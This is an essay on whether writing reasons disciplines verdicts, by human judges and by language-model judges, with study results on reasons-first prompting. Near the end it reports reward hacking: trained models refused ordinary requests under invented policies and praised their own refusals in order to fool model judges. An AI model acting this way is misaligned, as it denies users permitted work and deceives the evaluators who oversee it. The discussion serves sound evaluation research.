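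Judges who put their reasons in writing can still be swayed by sympathy. Katz describes an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, based on an appeal at an international tribunal, in which the rates at which judges upheld the conviction of two defendants differed by up to 45%, although the differences between the defendants were legally irrelevant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed law and policy but did not mention these differences. The experiment had no group of judges who gave no reasons, so we can't tell whether writing reduced the effect, but it clearly did not remove it.

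## Verdicts whose reasons are written by someone else or not at all

The judges in Liu's experiments had to write their own reasons. In many real courts a law clerk or one side's lawyer writes them, and in some nobody does. If writing an opinion disciplines a decision because the writer has to make the argument work, a judge who only signs the opinion should benefit less, and a judge whose court issues an order without reasons should not benefit at all.

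Posner made the first of these claims in 1995. In a passage that Oldfather quotes, he suggests that writing somehow connects the unconscious with the pen and this link "is lost to the judge who does not write". But he was describing where ideas come from. Judges might still notice a flaw in someone else's draft that they would not have found by writing the argument themselves.

### Clerks who draft and judges who edit

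Law clerks are usually recent graduates who work for a judge for a year or two. Oldfather says most American judges are now more likely to edit their clerks' drafts than to write opinions themselves, and attributes the change to workload. The federal appeals courts received 3,899 cases in 1960 and 60,661 in 2003. In *The Taciturn Judge*, Domnarski (2007) complains that clerks have come to dominate opinion writing at every level of the federal courts.

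Garrow (2005) argues in *The Brains Behind Blackmun* that Blackmun gave his clerks more control than any other justice of the past half-century whose papers were open. In August 1972, for example, his clerk George Frampton sent him revised drafts of the opinions in *Roe v. Wade* and its companion case from Georgia. Frampton told him that the right to privacy needed "considerable explanation", because the earlier draft had given it little more than a sentence and some citations. He regretted that he had run out of time to do more. Writing exposes gaps of this kind, but the clerk, rather than the justice, had to deal with this one.

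That autumn another clerk, Randall Bezanson, worked out how a state's power to regulate abortion should grow as a pregnancy went on. Blackmun adopted all his recommendations. They changed the rule the Court announced but not the verdict, because Texas would have lost under the earlier drafts too.

Blackmun's dissent in *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), about Georgia's law against sodomy, relied on the same right to privacy. Another clerk, Pamela Karlan, took the lead in writing it. When an interviewer asked nine years later whether *Roe* had led him to that position, Blackmun replied, "Never thought about that one, but maybe they go together." He later called the dissent his best opinion. Age might explain his reply about *Roe*, although Garrow saw no sign of decline in the recordings. If Blackmun had not considered the connection, he approved the dissent's argument without working through it.

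However, a judge can benefit from a clerk's difficulties if the clerk reports them. In *Garcia*, the clerk Scott McIntosh told Justice Blackmun that he could not find a workable test for the result Blackmun had voted for. This requires the clerk to be willing to say that she can't write a sound opinion for the result, and the judge to be willing to listen. A clerk who thinks her job is to defend the result may patch the argument without telling the judge, and one who dislikes the result may give up on it too soon.

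Editing a clerk's draft also tests its reasoning, and a judge should find it easier to be detached about a clerk's words than about her own. She can check whether a precedent supports the sentence that cites it, or notice that a step is missing. She is less likely to notice a contrary case the clerk left out, because nothing on the page points to it. She also may not check the draft very carefully. Alex Kozinski, then a federal appeals judge, wrote that the only guarantee against rubber-stamping is "each judge's sense of personal responsibility" (quoted in Garrow).

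### Findings written by one side's lawyer

Many trial judges have no clerk. *The Ghost in the Courtroom* (Ulate, 2019) reports that the median state court had more than 1,500 new cases per judge in 2008, not counting traffic cases. A judge who worked 2,000 hours a year would have had about 80 minutes per case, including any hearing. Some judges save time by asking a party's lawyer to write the findings or the whole opinion.

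In 1963 J. Skelly Wright, a federal judge, warned newly appointed trial judges against "simply signing what some lawyer puts under your nose". He thought lawyers drafting findings would properly state their own side's case as strongly as they could, and that such findings would not help an appeals court work out why the judge had decided as he did. His objection leaves open whether the judge would have reached a different verdict if he had written the findings himself.

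The Supreme Court quoted Wright the next year in *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas*. The trial judge there had announced his decision, asked the winning side to write the findings and adopted them word for word. Writing findings in that order cannot test the verdict. The judge is already committed to it, as a model is when it gives its verdict before its reasons, and a lawyer who finds that she cannot justify her client's victory in writing has no reason to tell him.

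A death penalty case from Alabama shows how little review a judge may give such a draft. Doyle Lee Hamm claimed that his trial lawyer had failed to present evidence of his brain damage. On Friday 3 December 1999, the state's lawyers submitted an 89-page "Proposed Memorandum Opinion". The judge signed it the following Monday without removing the word "Proposed". Judge Adalberto Jordan, on the federal appeals court that later heard the case, said of reviewing so much material in a day, "It just can't be done." His court criticised the shortcut but upheld the order because the standard of review required it to defer to the state court. Hamm might have lost even if the judge had written the opinion.

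Ulate regards a judge's edits to a lawyer's draft as a sign of at least some review, but they can be a weak sign. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), the trial judge tidied the style and made two minor changes of substance, and the appeals court still rebuked him for adopting a party's draft opinion as his own.

Judges would do better to ask both sides for drafts before deciding. They could then compare the best opinion each side could write, much as Liu's judges had to find reasons for both verdicts. Each side would also have an incentive to point out the other's mistakes. Ulate describes a Kentucky court that asked for both drafts but then adopted one verbatim. She proposes that judges let the opposing party reply to a draft and write the legal analysis themselves. Writing the analysis would restore the part of drafting most likely to expose a bad result, but it would also take time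 the judge was trying to save.

### Drafts written with AI

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order that cited two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw it out in June 2025 and suspected that an AI system had invented the cases. Looking up the citations would have exposed the problem, so the judge's approval was hardly a check on the draft.

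Two federal judges withdrew faulty rulings the following month. Julien Neals's opinion refusing to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit in New Jersey contained false quotations and misreported the outcomes of other cases. Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in education listed plaintiffs who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October 2025, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, and Wingate said a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the rulings had gone out before the usual checks.

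Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law. He replaced the faulty passages without changing the result, so those passages were probably not what had persuaded him. He may still have had good grounds for the verdict before anyone started drafting.

In July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that allows judges and their staff to use AI. It warns them not to delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and tells them to verify AI output. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated that October, makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name. Both rely on judges to review drafts carefully, and therefore on the sense of responsibility that Kozinski described.

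A model is also less likely than a clerk to report, as McIntosh did, that the law does not support the result. A judge who asks a model for an opinion in the landlord's favour will usually get a fluent one, and could get an equally fluent one for the tenant, so she learns little from the fact that the model could write it. She would learn more by asking for both opinions, or for the strongest objection to the side she prefers.

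Lawyers have long expected a ready-made draft to sway the judges who receive it. In 1972 Frampton urged Blackmun to circulate his draft before the abortion cases were reargued because "it might well influence voting". No one seems to have tested this by giving some judges a finished opinion and asking others to write their own. The nearest evidence comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set to favour one answer. Those people's posts leaned towards that answer, and so did their views in a survey afterwards.

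These people were writing their own posts with suggestions, whereas a judge given a draft has a complete text to approve and law to check it against. The result still counts against the assumption that a draft only saves typing. An experiment could give judges the same case and randomly vary which side the draft favoured. If the verdicts followed the draft, whoever chose the prompt would have helped decide the case.

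### Appeals decided without an opinion

Forty-two American states have an intermediate appeals court, which sits between the trial courts and the state's highest court and hears the only appeal that most litigants get. Milner (2025), in *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts*, finds that nine of these states let the court decide an appeal without writing anything. Several others encourage a short form of opinion.

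She rejects four defences of writing less: that courts correcting errors do not need to explain much, that judges can decide from the parties' arguments and the trial court's ruling, that clerks write most of the opinions anyway, and that writing takes too long. The argument about clerks is especially weak if drafting helps to expose mistakes, because judges would no longer learn of any mistakes the clerks would have found while writing.

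The second defence is stronger for easy cases, but a court that skips the opinion has to identify those cases in advance, and Oldfather doubts that judges can do this reliably. Milner's survey covers rules and does not compare the accuracy of courts that write opinions with that of courts that don't, so it cannot show how many verdicts would change if every appeal required an opinion.

Milner points out that a short opinion that answers the parties' arguments can be better than a longer one assembled from a template. Suppose a tenant argues on appeal that the trial judge ignored her email. To write even two sentences explaining why the email did not count as notice, the judges would need an answer to her argument. They could write three pages on the general duties of appeals courts without one, because those pages would fit a ruling for either side.

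AI will let courts produce those three pages with almost no effort. Milner expects the quality of decisions to decline if courts adopt AI but keep their present rules and habits, though she thinks it could improve their work if they reconsidered both. Courts will have a weaker excuse when they say that opinions take too long to produce, and readers will have less reason to infer from a published opinion that the court must have thought about the case.

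### Emergency orders and the lock-in argument

The US Supreme Court often has to decide whether a law or policy can take effect while a lawsuit about it continues. A party may ask for a stay, which suspends a lower court's order in the meantime. The justices usually decide these emergency applications within weeks and without oral argument, and they often give no majority opinion. These rulings are part of what the law professor William Baude named the "shadow docket" in 2015, as Stephen Vladeck explains in Judicature's *The Docket Debate*.

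When the Supreme Court issues an order without reasons, five justices have to agree on the result, but they don't have to agree on the reasons for it. In *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), a trial judge had blocked all of an Idaho law restricting medical treatment for transgender minors. The Court let Idaho enforce the law against everyone except the two young people who had sued. The order itself gave no reasons. Neil Gorsuch explained his vote in an opinion that two other justices joined, and Brett Kavanaugh explained his in one that Amy Coney Barrett joined, so neither explanation had a majority.

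Gorsuch defended the practice by arguing that American judges have always dealt with such requests in brief orders and could not manage their caseloads otherwise. Kavanaugh was cautious about writing opinions for a different reason. To decide whether to grant a stay, the justices often have to estimate quickly who will eventually win. An opinion explaining that estimate could create a "lock-in effect", he wrote, because lower courts might treat it as settling the case. They would then stop working through the question independently, and the Supreme Court would lose the benefit of their views. He conceded that a bare order could have the same effect to a lesser degree.

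This argument concerns how opinions affect their readers, and does not imply that writing them makes the justices think less well. Kavanaugh came closer to that claim in a speech in Kansas City on 31 July 2025, which Bloomberg Law reported in *Kavanaugh Defends Court Silence on Explaining Trump Orders* (2025). According to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, he said that the Court was writing more in emergency cases than it used to, but that an opinion carried a risk of "making a snap judgment". His worry seems to be that an opinion will commit the justices as well as the lower courts. This resembles Oldfather's conjecture that writers become committed to a draft, and there is no more direct evidence for it in this setting.

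Elena Kagan had argued for more explanation at another conference a week earlier. She cited an order that let mass layoffs at the Department of Education proceed but did not address the issues in the briefs. She said the Court did not need to produce 50 pages: "One or two pages would do." Daily Journal's *Justice Kagan reflects on dissent, urges caution in use of emergency docket* also reports her concern that lower courts cannot tell what such orders mean.

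Sometimes one justice explains a result that others supported without giving reasons. In September 2025 the Court suspended a judge's order that barred immigration agents in the Los Angeles area from stopping people solely on the basis of their apparent race, language, location or type of work. *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2026), a law journal's analysis, recounts that only Kavanaugh wrote in support of the Court's decision. Readers cannot tell from the Court's order whether the other justices in the majority agreed with him, had better reasons or had none that would have held up in writing.

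The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy organisation, replies to Kavanaugh that a temporary order often settles a case in practice. If the government has deported someone or dismantled an agency, the final ruling may come too late to reverse it. Kavanaugh accepted a similar point in a footnote in *Labrador*. He wrote that the Court sometimes found it important to issue opinions in emergency cases during the Covid-19 pandemic, partly because people expected the pandemic to end before any final ruling. The same reasoning would support issuing opinions whenever a temporary order is likely to decide the outcome.

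The Supreme Court justices again debated whether to explain interim orders in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), a case about California policies that kept schools from telling parents about a child's gender transition without the child's consent. This time the majority gave seven pages of reasons for siding with the parents at the interim stage. Barrett wrote separately that the Court has to balance "lock-in risk" against the "transparency cost" of saying too little. She thought an explanation was justified here because lower courts had misread a recent precedent and because Kagan's objection would have made an unreasoned order unwise. Vladeck objects in *The Court's (Selective) Impatience is a Vice* that the same considerations were present in many cases the Court left unexplained.

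Barrett's balance also leaves out a possible benefit to the justices themselves. Transparency helps lower courts, litigants and the public, but writing an opinion may also show the justices that their first view was wrong. Kagan's dissent comes closer to recognising this. In extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justices Debate Emergency Docket in Parental Rights / Gender Transition Concealment Case* (2026), she lists opinion writing, along with full briefing, oral argument and discussion, among the procedures that help the Court "think through the best legal rationale" and the scope of a decision. She is talking more about the grounds for a decision than about who wins, and she does not claim that writing alone would be enough.

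Kagan's criticism of *Mirabelli* suggests that it would not. The majority wrote an opinion, and she still thought that it "already knows what it thinks". She also predicted that officials and lower courts would treat the opinion as conclusive despite the word "likely", which is the effect Kavanaugh fears. But Kagan would have left the issue for an ordinary case with full argument, while Kavanaugh's position in *Labrador* was that the Court must grant or deny every application it receives.

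Writing reasons also takes time that an emergency may not allow. In August 2026 the Court issued a ten-page majority opinion in *Trump v. California*, a dispute about rules for postal ballots, four weeks after the government applied. The Manhattan Institute's *How Long Did Justice Jackson's "Kafkaesque Nightmare" Dissent Hold Up* criticizes the delay and suggests that a dissent may have caused it. But the decision came only 12 days after the government's last brief, so a reasoned opinion can be fairly quick even in a contested case.

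If lock-in comes from lower courts reading the opinion, the justices could avoid it by drafting an opinion privately before the final vote and publishing only a short order. They would still have to find out whether they could justify the result in writing, and nobody could cite the draft. But they would not have to answer to outside readers, and Wald considered having to do so a large part of what makes a judge careful. And if Kavanaugh is right that a hasty opinion can also commit the justices who write it, keeping the draft private would not remove that danger.

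## Model judges told to reason before or after the verdict

A researcher can test whether giving reasons changes a model judge's verdict by making a small change to the prompt. The prompt can ask for reasons and then a verdict, a verdict and then reasons, or a verdict alone. A similar experiment on the Supreme Court would require the justices to decide the same emergency application twice, once with an opinion to write and once without, which nobody can arrange.

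A new prompt may change a model's verdicts without improving them. It may also make the model more consistent, so that it gives the same answer each time, even if that answer is wrong. To test whether the verdicts are more accurate, a researcher has to compare them with an outside standard, such as expert opinions.

### The arithmetic of the two orders

With the reasons first, a model's verdict depends on the reasons it has just written. Say that a model judge is comparing answer A with answer B. Some of the reasons it might write make a win for A likelier than others do, so its overall chance of choosing A is an average over every possible set of reasons *r*:

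P(A | case) = Σ P(*r* | case) × P(A | case, *r*), summed over all *r*.

Take an invented example with only two kinds of reasons. With probability 0.6 the model writes mainly about A's faults, and then chooses A 20% of the time. With probability 0.4 it writes mainly about A's merits, and then chooses A 90% of the time. Overall, A wins with probability

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48.

Asked for a verdict outright, the same model chooses A with probability 0.65, whatever reasons it writes afterwards.

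The two figures need not match. The model picks A with probability 0.65 when it gives its verdict first, and 0.48 when it first writes a paragraph of reasons, which is more likely to be about A's faults than its merits. A reader also can't tell from the reasons alone whether they came before or after the verdict. When reasons come first, 75% of A's wins (0.36 / 0.48) follow a paragraph about its merits. The model might praise A just as often after choosing it, when the praise could not have affected the choice.

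The gap can be much larger if the software always takes the more likely option. The model then always writes about A's faults and chooses B when it gives reasons first, but always chooses A when it gives the verdict first.

The example also shows that changing a verdict is different from making it more consistent or more accurate. Two reasons-first runs agree about 50% of the time (0.48² + 0.52²) and two verdict-first runs about 55% (0.65² + 0.35²), so the verdict-first order is slightly more consistent. It is also more accurate if A is the better answer (right 65% of the time, compared with 48% for reasons-first), but less accurate if B is better (35% compared with 52%).

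The probability of a verdict is also easier to measure when the verdict comes first, because software can read the 0.65 directly from the model's probabilities for the next token. When the reasons come first, the same reading gives 0.2 or 0.9, depending on which reasons the model wrote, so a researcher needs many runs to find the average of 0.48.

### Reasoning before the reply

If a model writes a chain of thought *t* before its reply, the probability that the reply opens with a verdict for A is

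Σ P(*t* | case) × P(A | case, *t*), summed over all *t*,

which has the same form as the reasons-first average, even though the reply puts the verdict first. The model is like a judge who writes a long private memo and then chooses whether to announce the winner at the top or the bottom of the published opinion.

An experiment on such a model can still find a difference between the two formats, but only the position of a short summary has changed. To test the effect of reasoning itself, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the chain of thought. Whether the model has already settled on a verdict before it starts to write is a separate question.

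### The dialogue scores of 2024

The experiment by Chen and colleagues on GPT models is now mainly of historical interest, but its design included a useful check. Besides the two orders, it had a format that asked for a score and no reasons. These are the mean scores for three of the models when the prompt described the output it wanted, with higher scores meaning worse dialogues:

| Model | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
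|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023 version) | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

In the first two formats, the model has written no reasons when it gives the score, so any real difference between them must come from the request for reasons. For the June version of GPT-4, this difference was 0.13 points, and putting the reasons first added another 2.08, so the order seems to have mattered a great deal. For the November version, asking for reasons raised the score by 0.95 points, while putting them first lowered it by 0.15. A researcher who compared only the score-only and reasons-first prompts would have credited the November version's reasons with an effect that came almost entirely from the wording of the request.

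The effect of order also depended on the rest of the prompt. Chen and colleagues had added five special rules, including one to prioritize the number of problems over their impact and one to weight the worst aspects more heavily instead of averaging. When they removed the rules, most scores fell and the differences between formats shrank. They tested this on only one set of dialogues, though with 50 runs for each model and format.

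A plausible explanation is that the rule about counting problems has more effect when the model has already listed the problems before scoring and can apply the rule to its list. The prompt also told the model to "point out the issues" when giving its reasons, so writing them first was likely to make the score harsher. If the prompt had asked for the strengths of the dialogues instead, the reasons-first scores might have been milder.

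### Explanations and consistency

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether explanations make model judges more consistent. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had thirteen models compare every pair of answers twice, swapping which answer came first. A consistent model should choose the same answer both times, or call a tie both times. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers for the easy comparisons, and a single model wrote all six for the hard ones.

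In the main experiment, the models explained their verdicts before giving them. In a follow-up, they gave only the verdict. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which six of the models were inconsistent:

| Model | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
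| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

On easy pairs, ten of the thirteen models became less consistent when they gave no explanation. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent, three of them by 0.6 percentage points or less. The other three, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, were also more consistent without explanations on easy pairs. The effect therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the comparison.

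Feng and colleagues think the results on hard pairs depend on the models' ability, and that weaker models need to explain their verdicts while the best ones do as well or better without explaining. GPT-4o mini does not fit this account. It was the second least consistent model on hard pairs with explanations and improved markedly without them. The small Qwen3-4B hardly changed when explanations were removed, while the larger Qwen3-30B became far worse. Some of the thirteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, also reason before they reply, so the verdict-only prompt removed their visible explanation but probably not their reasoning.

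Explanations had a different effect on another kind of consistency, whether a model's separate scores for two answers agreed with its direct comparison of them. On hard pairs, nine of the thirteen models were more consistent without explanations, though the gain was negligible for GPT-5 Chat. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of agreement rose from 32.5% with explanations to 40.4% without them.

More text before the verdict does not always help. When Feng and colleagues had three copies of Qwen3-4B debate each comparison in different roles, inconsistency on easy pairs rose from 12.9% to 33.4%. Inconsistency fell by 16.1% when a model instead wrote its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair. A model that writes new reasons for each pair can stress accuracy in one comparison and brevity in the next. Criteria fixed in advance make that harder, much as an earlier ruling restricts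 which standard a court can apply in a later case.

These consistency results don't measure accuracy directly, since a model that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless. Feng and colleagues found that, across the thirteen models, the more consistent ones also tended to make fewer errors on 599 questions with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89). Consistency is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between models, but a prompt that makes one model more consistent may not make it more accurate.

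### A reasons-first format that changed few verdicts

A more recent check by Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) found that a reasons-first format made little difference. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, they had chatbots discuss contested topics such as abortion and pension reform with a simulated user. A model judge, Qwen3.5-397B, then read each conversation and decided whether the chatbot ended up agreeing with a claim, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing to engage.

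A second run of the model judge on 300 of the conversations tested whether the prompt mattered. The new prompt told the judge to reason before committing to a verdict and to write its evidence and rationale first. The verdict changed in 24 of the 299 conversations that had valid verdicts in both runs.

A model can give different verdicts on two runs of the same prompt, so some or all of the 24 verdicts (8%) that Qwen3.5 changed under the new format might have changed anyway. Nogueira and colleagues do not report a second run with the original prompt, which would have provided a baseline. They did repeat 148 conversations from the beginning and found that 79.1% got the same verdict, but the chatbot may have said different things in the new conversations.

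Feng and colleagues provide a rough baseline. They ran a model judge 20 times on each of 800 comparisons and estimated that a single verdict has at least a 97% chance of matching the most common one for that comparison. If 3% of verdicts differ from the most common one, two runs of the same prompt will disagree in about 6% of cases (2 × 0.03 × 0.97). On 299 conversations that would be about 17 changes, leaving only seven to attribute to the new format. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so Qwen3.5 may be more or less stable than this. Judging the 300 conversations again to get a proper baseline would have cost about $1.40 at the prices Nogueira and colleagues report.

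They regard the 24 changes as noise on ambiguous conversations. Eight verdicts, the largest group, went from "neutral" to "agree", and three went from "neutral" to "disagree". Having to cite evidence might lead a model judge to find a position in a balanced reply, but the numbers are too small to show this.

The new prompt also changed the output format, and it is unclear whether the original prompt already had the model give its rationale before its verdict. If Qwen3.5 was writing a chain of thought before its reply, it reasoned before giving a verdict under both prompts. The check is good evidence that these verdicts are fairly robust to a change of prompt, but weak evidence about how reasoning first affects them.

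### Agreement with people

Some studies compare the models' verdicts with human opinion. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, had experts rate 700 real chatbot conversations from 1 to 5 and asked three Qwen models to do the same in different formats. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

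| Model | Reasons, then score | Score, then reasons | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |

All three models agreed least with the experts when they gave reasons first. For Qwen3-14B, the gap between the two orders is too small to tell them apart, since its results varied by about 0.03 between subsets of the data. The gap is more suggestive for Qwen3-Max and very large for Qwen2.5-14B.

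Part of that collapse may be a change in how the model used the scale. The Pearson correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together regardless of their overall level, fell much less, from 0.577 to 0.476. The model seems to have kept a fairly sensible ranking but given scores that were too high, too low or too bunched together. Developers could correct much of that error by rescaling the scores, but rescaling would not fix a bad ranking.

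Sun and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B did worse with reasons because it invented justifications. They also say that Qwen3-Max's best result confirms that stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning. But Qwen3-Max got that result when the score came before the reasons, so the written reasons cannot have helped. The prompt did tell the model to work out a rationale and base the score on it, then print the score first. A model could write out the rationale before the score only if it had a chain of thought.

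The reasons in this experiment were also only one sentence long. Writing one sentence may commit a model to a single feature of a conversation, such as its length, without giving it room to consider the others. Oldfather expected something similar of human judges when a decision rests on an overall impression that is hard to put into words. The researchers were promoting a method that reads a score from a model's internal activity without having it write anything, so poor results for written judgments suited their argument. However, they compared their method with each model's best format.

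*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes models trained to reason at length before choosing the better of two answers. As a control, the researchers trained other models from the same starting point, on the same data, to give the verdict directly. This table shows their accuracy (%) on RewardBench, a standard test for this task:

| Model | Reasoning problems | Chat | Harder chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
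| Smaller, direct | 79.5 | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 |
| Smaller, reasons first | 90.0 | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 |
| Larger, direct | 90.9 | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
| Larger, reasons first | 98.3 | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 |

Reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy on reasoning problems by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 7.4 for the larger one. Averaged over the other three categories, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 80.4% to 79.6% for the smaller model and from 90.2% to 88.8% for the larger. So the overall improvement came entirely from problems whose answers a model can work out. A model that writes out the steps has a good chance of finding an algebra mistake in an answer, but it has nothing comparable to check when it judges which of two friendly replies is better.

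On a separate test in which people had labelled the better answer, reasoning first raised agreement with those labels from 70.3% to 72.9% for the smaller model and from 76.7% to 78.8% for the larger one. These gains are modest, but they contradict any general claim that reasoning makes model judges agree less with people. The direct versions may have been at a disadvantage because they had to unlearn the starting models' habit of writing long chains of thought.

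The type of task probably explains some of the disagreement between these two studies, and training may explain more. Qwen2.5-14B had no special training in judging. Other developers built M-Prometheus from it and trained the new model to write feedback before a score. In the study by Sun and colleagues, M-Prometheus reached an alpha of 0.49 with the experts. That is twice the alpha of Qwen2.5-14B when it gave reasons first, but below its alpha when it gave only a score.

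### Agreement with a stronger model

Some models can work with or without a chain of thought, which allows a cleaner comparison. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models of several sizes score replies from 0 to 9 in both modes. They treated the scores of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct.

Before any extra training, the models' verdicts generally matched this standard more closely when they reasoned first, except for the smallest model, which often skipped the reasoning even with reasoning mode on. The researchers then trained both kinds of model judge on gpt-oss-120b's scores, and the gap between them narrowed considerably.

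Even the original gap may not reflect greater accuracy. The standard reasons at length before scoring, so a model that also reasons first may agree with it partly because they share tendencies and mistakes. The comparison after training was also uneven, because the reasoning versions were trained on the text of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, while the direct versions were trained only on its scores.

The difference became much larger when Liu and colleagues used the model judges to train other models. Models trained on scores from direct judges learned to exploit them, so their scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Giving the direct judges criteria written by gpt-oss-120b did not solve the problem. Models trained on scores from reasoning judges went on to score very well with gpt-oss-120b too.

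The researchers read these successful models' outputs and found that many of the high scores came from a trick. The model would refuse the request for breaking a usage policy, invent a policy that covered it, and add an assessment that the refusal was correct. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark. A small Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of the creative writing comparisons.

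The invented policy may have worked because it gave the model judges a ready-made justification for a high score, as a lawyer's proposed findings give a trial judge one for a ruling. Training with judges that reasoned before scoring had led the model to write refusals, so a person who asked for a story would have received a refusal instead.

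## How often a model's verdict changes while it writes

Comparing two prompts shows whether a model's verdicts differ between two sets of runs, but not whether the model changed its verdict during a single run, as Kennedy changed his between drafts. To find that out, researchers need to know which verdict the model would have given before it wrote its reasons, at intervals while it wrote them, and at the end.

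Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, get these readings by first letting the model write a complete chain of thought. They then cut off a copy of the text after each sentence, add a marker that ends the reasoning and the first few characters of an answer, and have the model complete the answer. Working on copies leaves the original text unchanged. The Supreme Court would have to poll the justices every evening to get a similar record, and the polling might affect their votes.

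Suppose a model judge has to pick the best of four summaries, A to D, and writes ten sentences of 20 tokens each. In this invented trace, the last column shows the answer the model would give if stopped at that point.

| Sentences written | Subject of the latest sentence | Answer if stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | C |
| 1 | The task | C |
| 2 | B's clear style | B |
| 3 | B's missing conclusion | C |
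| 4 | C's good coverage | C |
| 5 | A wrong date in C | D |
| 6 to 10 | D's accuracy and balance | D each time |

The answer changes three times, but B lasts for only one reading. Datta and colleagues call such a brief change a transient flip. They also report smoothed results, which count a new answer only if it lasts for several readings in a row. Smoothing leaves one switch here, from C to D. The last five sentences, half of the text, come after that switch. Those sentences may be rationalisation, or they may be a check that could have overturned D.

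A forced answer shows what the model would write if it had to stop, which is not quite the same as a decision. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes between whether a model can give the right answer at some point and whether it has committed to that answer. The analysis also excludes cases in which the model keeps calculating when asked for an answer, since that answer would depend on reasoning written after the point where the model was interrupted.

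### Model judges that open with one letter and choose the other

The closest match to a judicial opinion that "won't write", meaning the judge can't justify the verdict when drafting the reasons, comes from an experiment by Villuri and colleagues. The prompt told small language models acting as judges to answer with exactly one character, X or Y, but they sometimes kept writing. Occasionally they opened with one response's letter and ended by choosing the other.

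Villuri and colleagues checked 300 comparisons for each of four models, in all of which the model opened with a verdict letter. Where they could identify a final verdict, it contradicted the opening letter in 15 of 271 cases for Qwen3-4B (5.5%), 14 of 257 for Phi-3.5-mini (5.4%), 8 of 285 for Qwen3-8B (2.8%) and none of 300 for Llama-3.1-8B. The overall rate was about 3% (37 of 1,113). Burger Court justices switched 7.5% of their votes, but most of them were not writing the majority opinion at the time.

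These cases resemble Kennedy's switch more closely than a forced answer does, because the model wrote the first verdict and nobody interrupted it. But the prompt gave it no reason to test that verdict. A prompt that asked for an explanation, or for objections to the first answer, might produce a different rate of changed verdicts.

The switches may not be corrections either. Villuri and colleagues do not report how many of the 37 ended on the better response, and some may have been close calls. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two larger model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, compared the same pairs of responses ten times with the same settings, and their verdicts changed on roughly 3% to 8% of the reruns. If a model is almost equally likely to choose either response, it may open with one letter and finish with the other without finding anything wrong with its first choice.

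### When the first token is not a verdict

Many evaluation programs save time by reading a model's verdict from the probabilities of its first token. If the most likely first token is not a verdict letter, the program may ignore it and choose the more probable letter. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of beginning with "To", as in "To compare these responses", a 0.2% chance of beginning with X and a 0.1% chance of beginning with Y. The program would record a verdict for X, although the model would most likely have started an analysis.

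On JudgeBench, a test that includes many technical questions, the three Qwen3 models failed to open with a verdict letter on 12% to 49% of pairs in at least one of the two orders of presentation. Villuri and colleagues pooled 924 such pairs and compared the verdicts across the two orders. The forced reading picked a different response after the swap on 829 pairs (90%), compared with 439 (48%) when they let the model finish. On 827 of those 829 pairs, the forced reading picked whichever response came first in both orders.

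A researcher who treated the forced reading as the model's initial verdict would record a switch whenever the finished reply chose the second response. Many of those switches would be false, because the model had not reached a verdict before it started writing. The accuracy of these verdicts was close to chance in both the forced readings and the finished replies.

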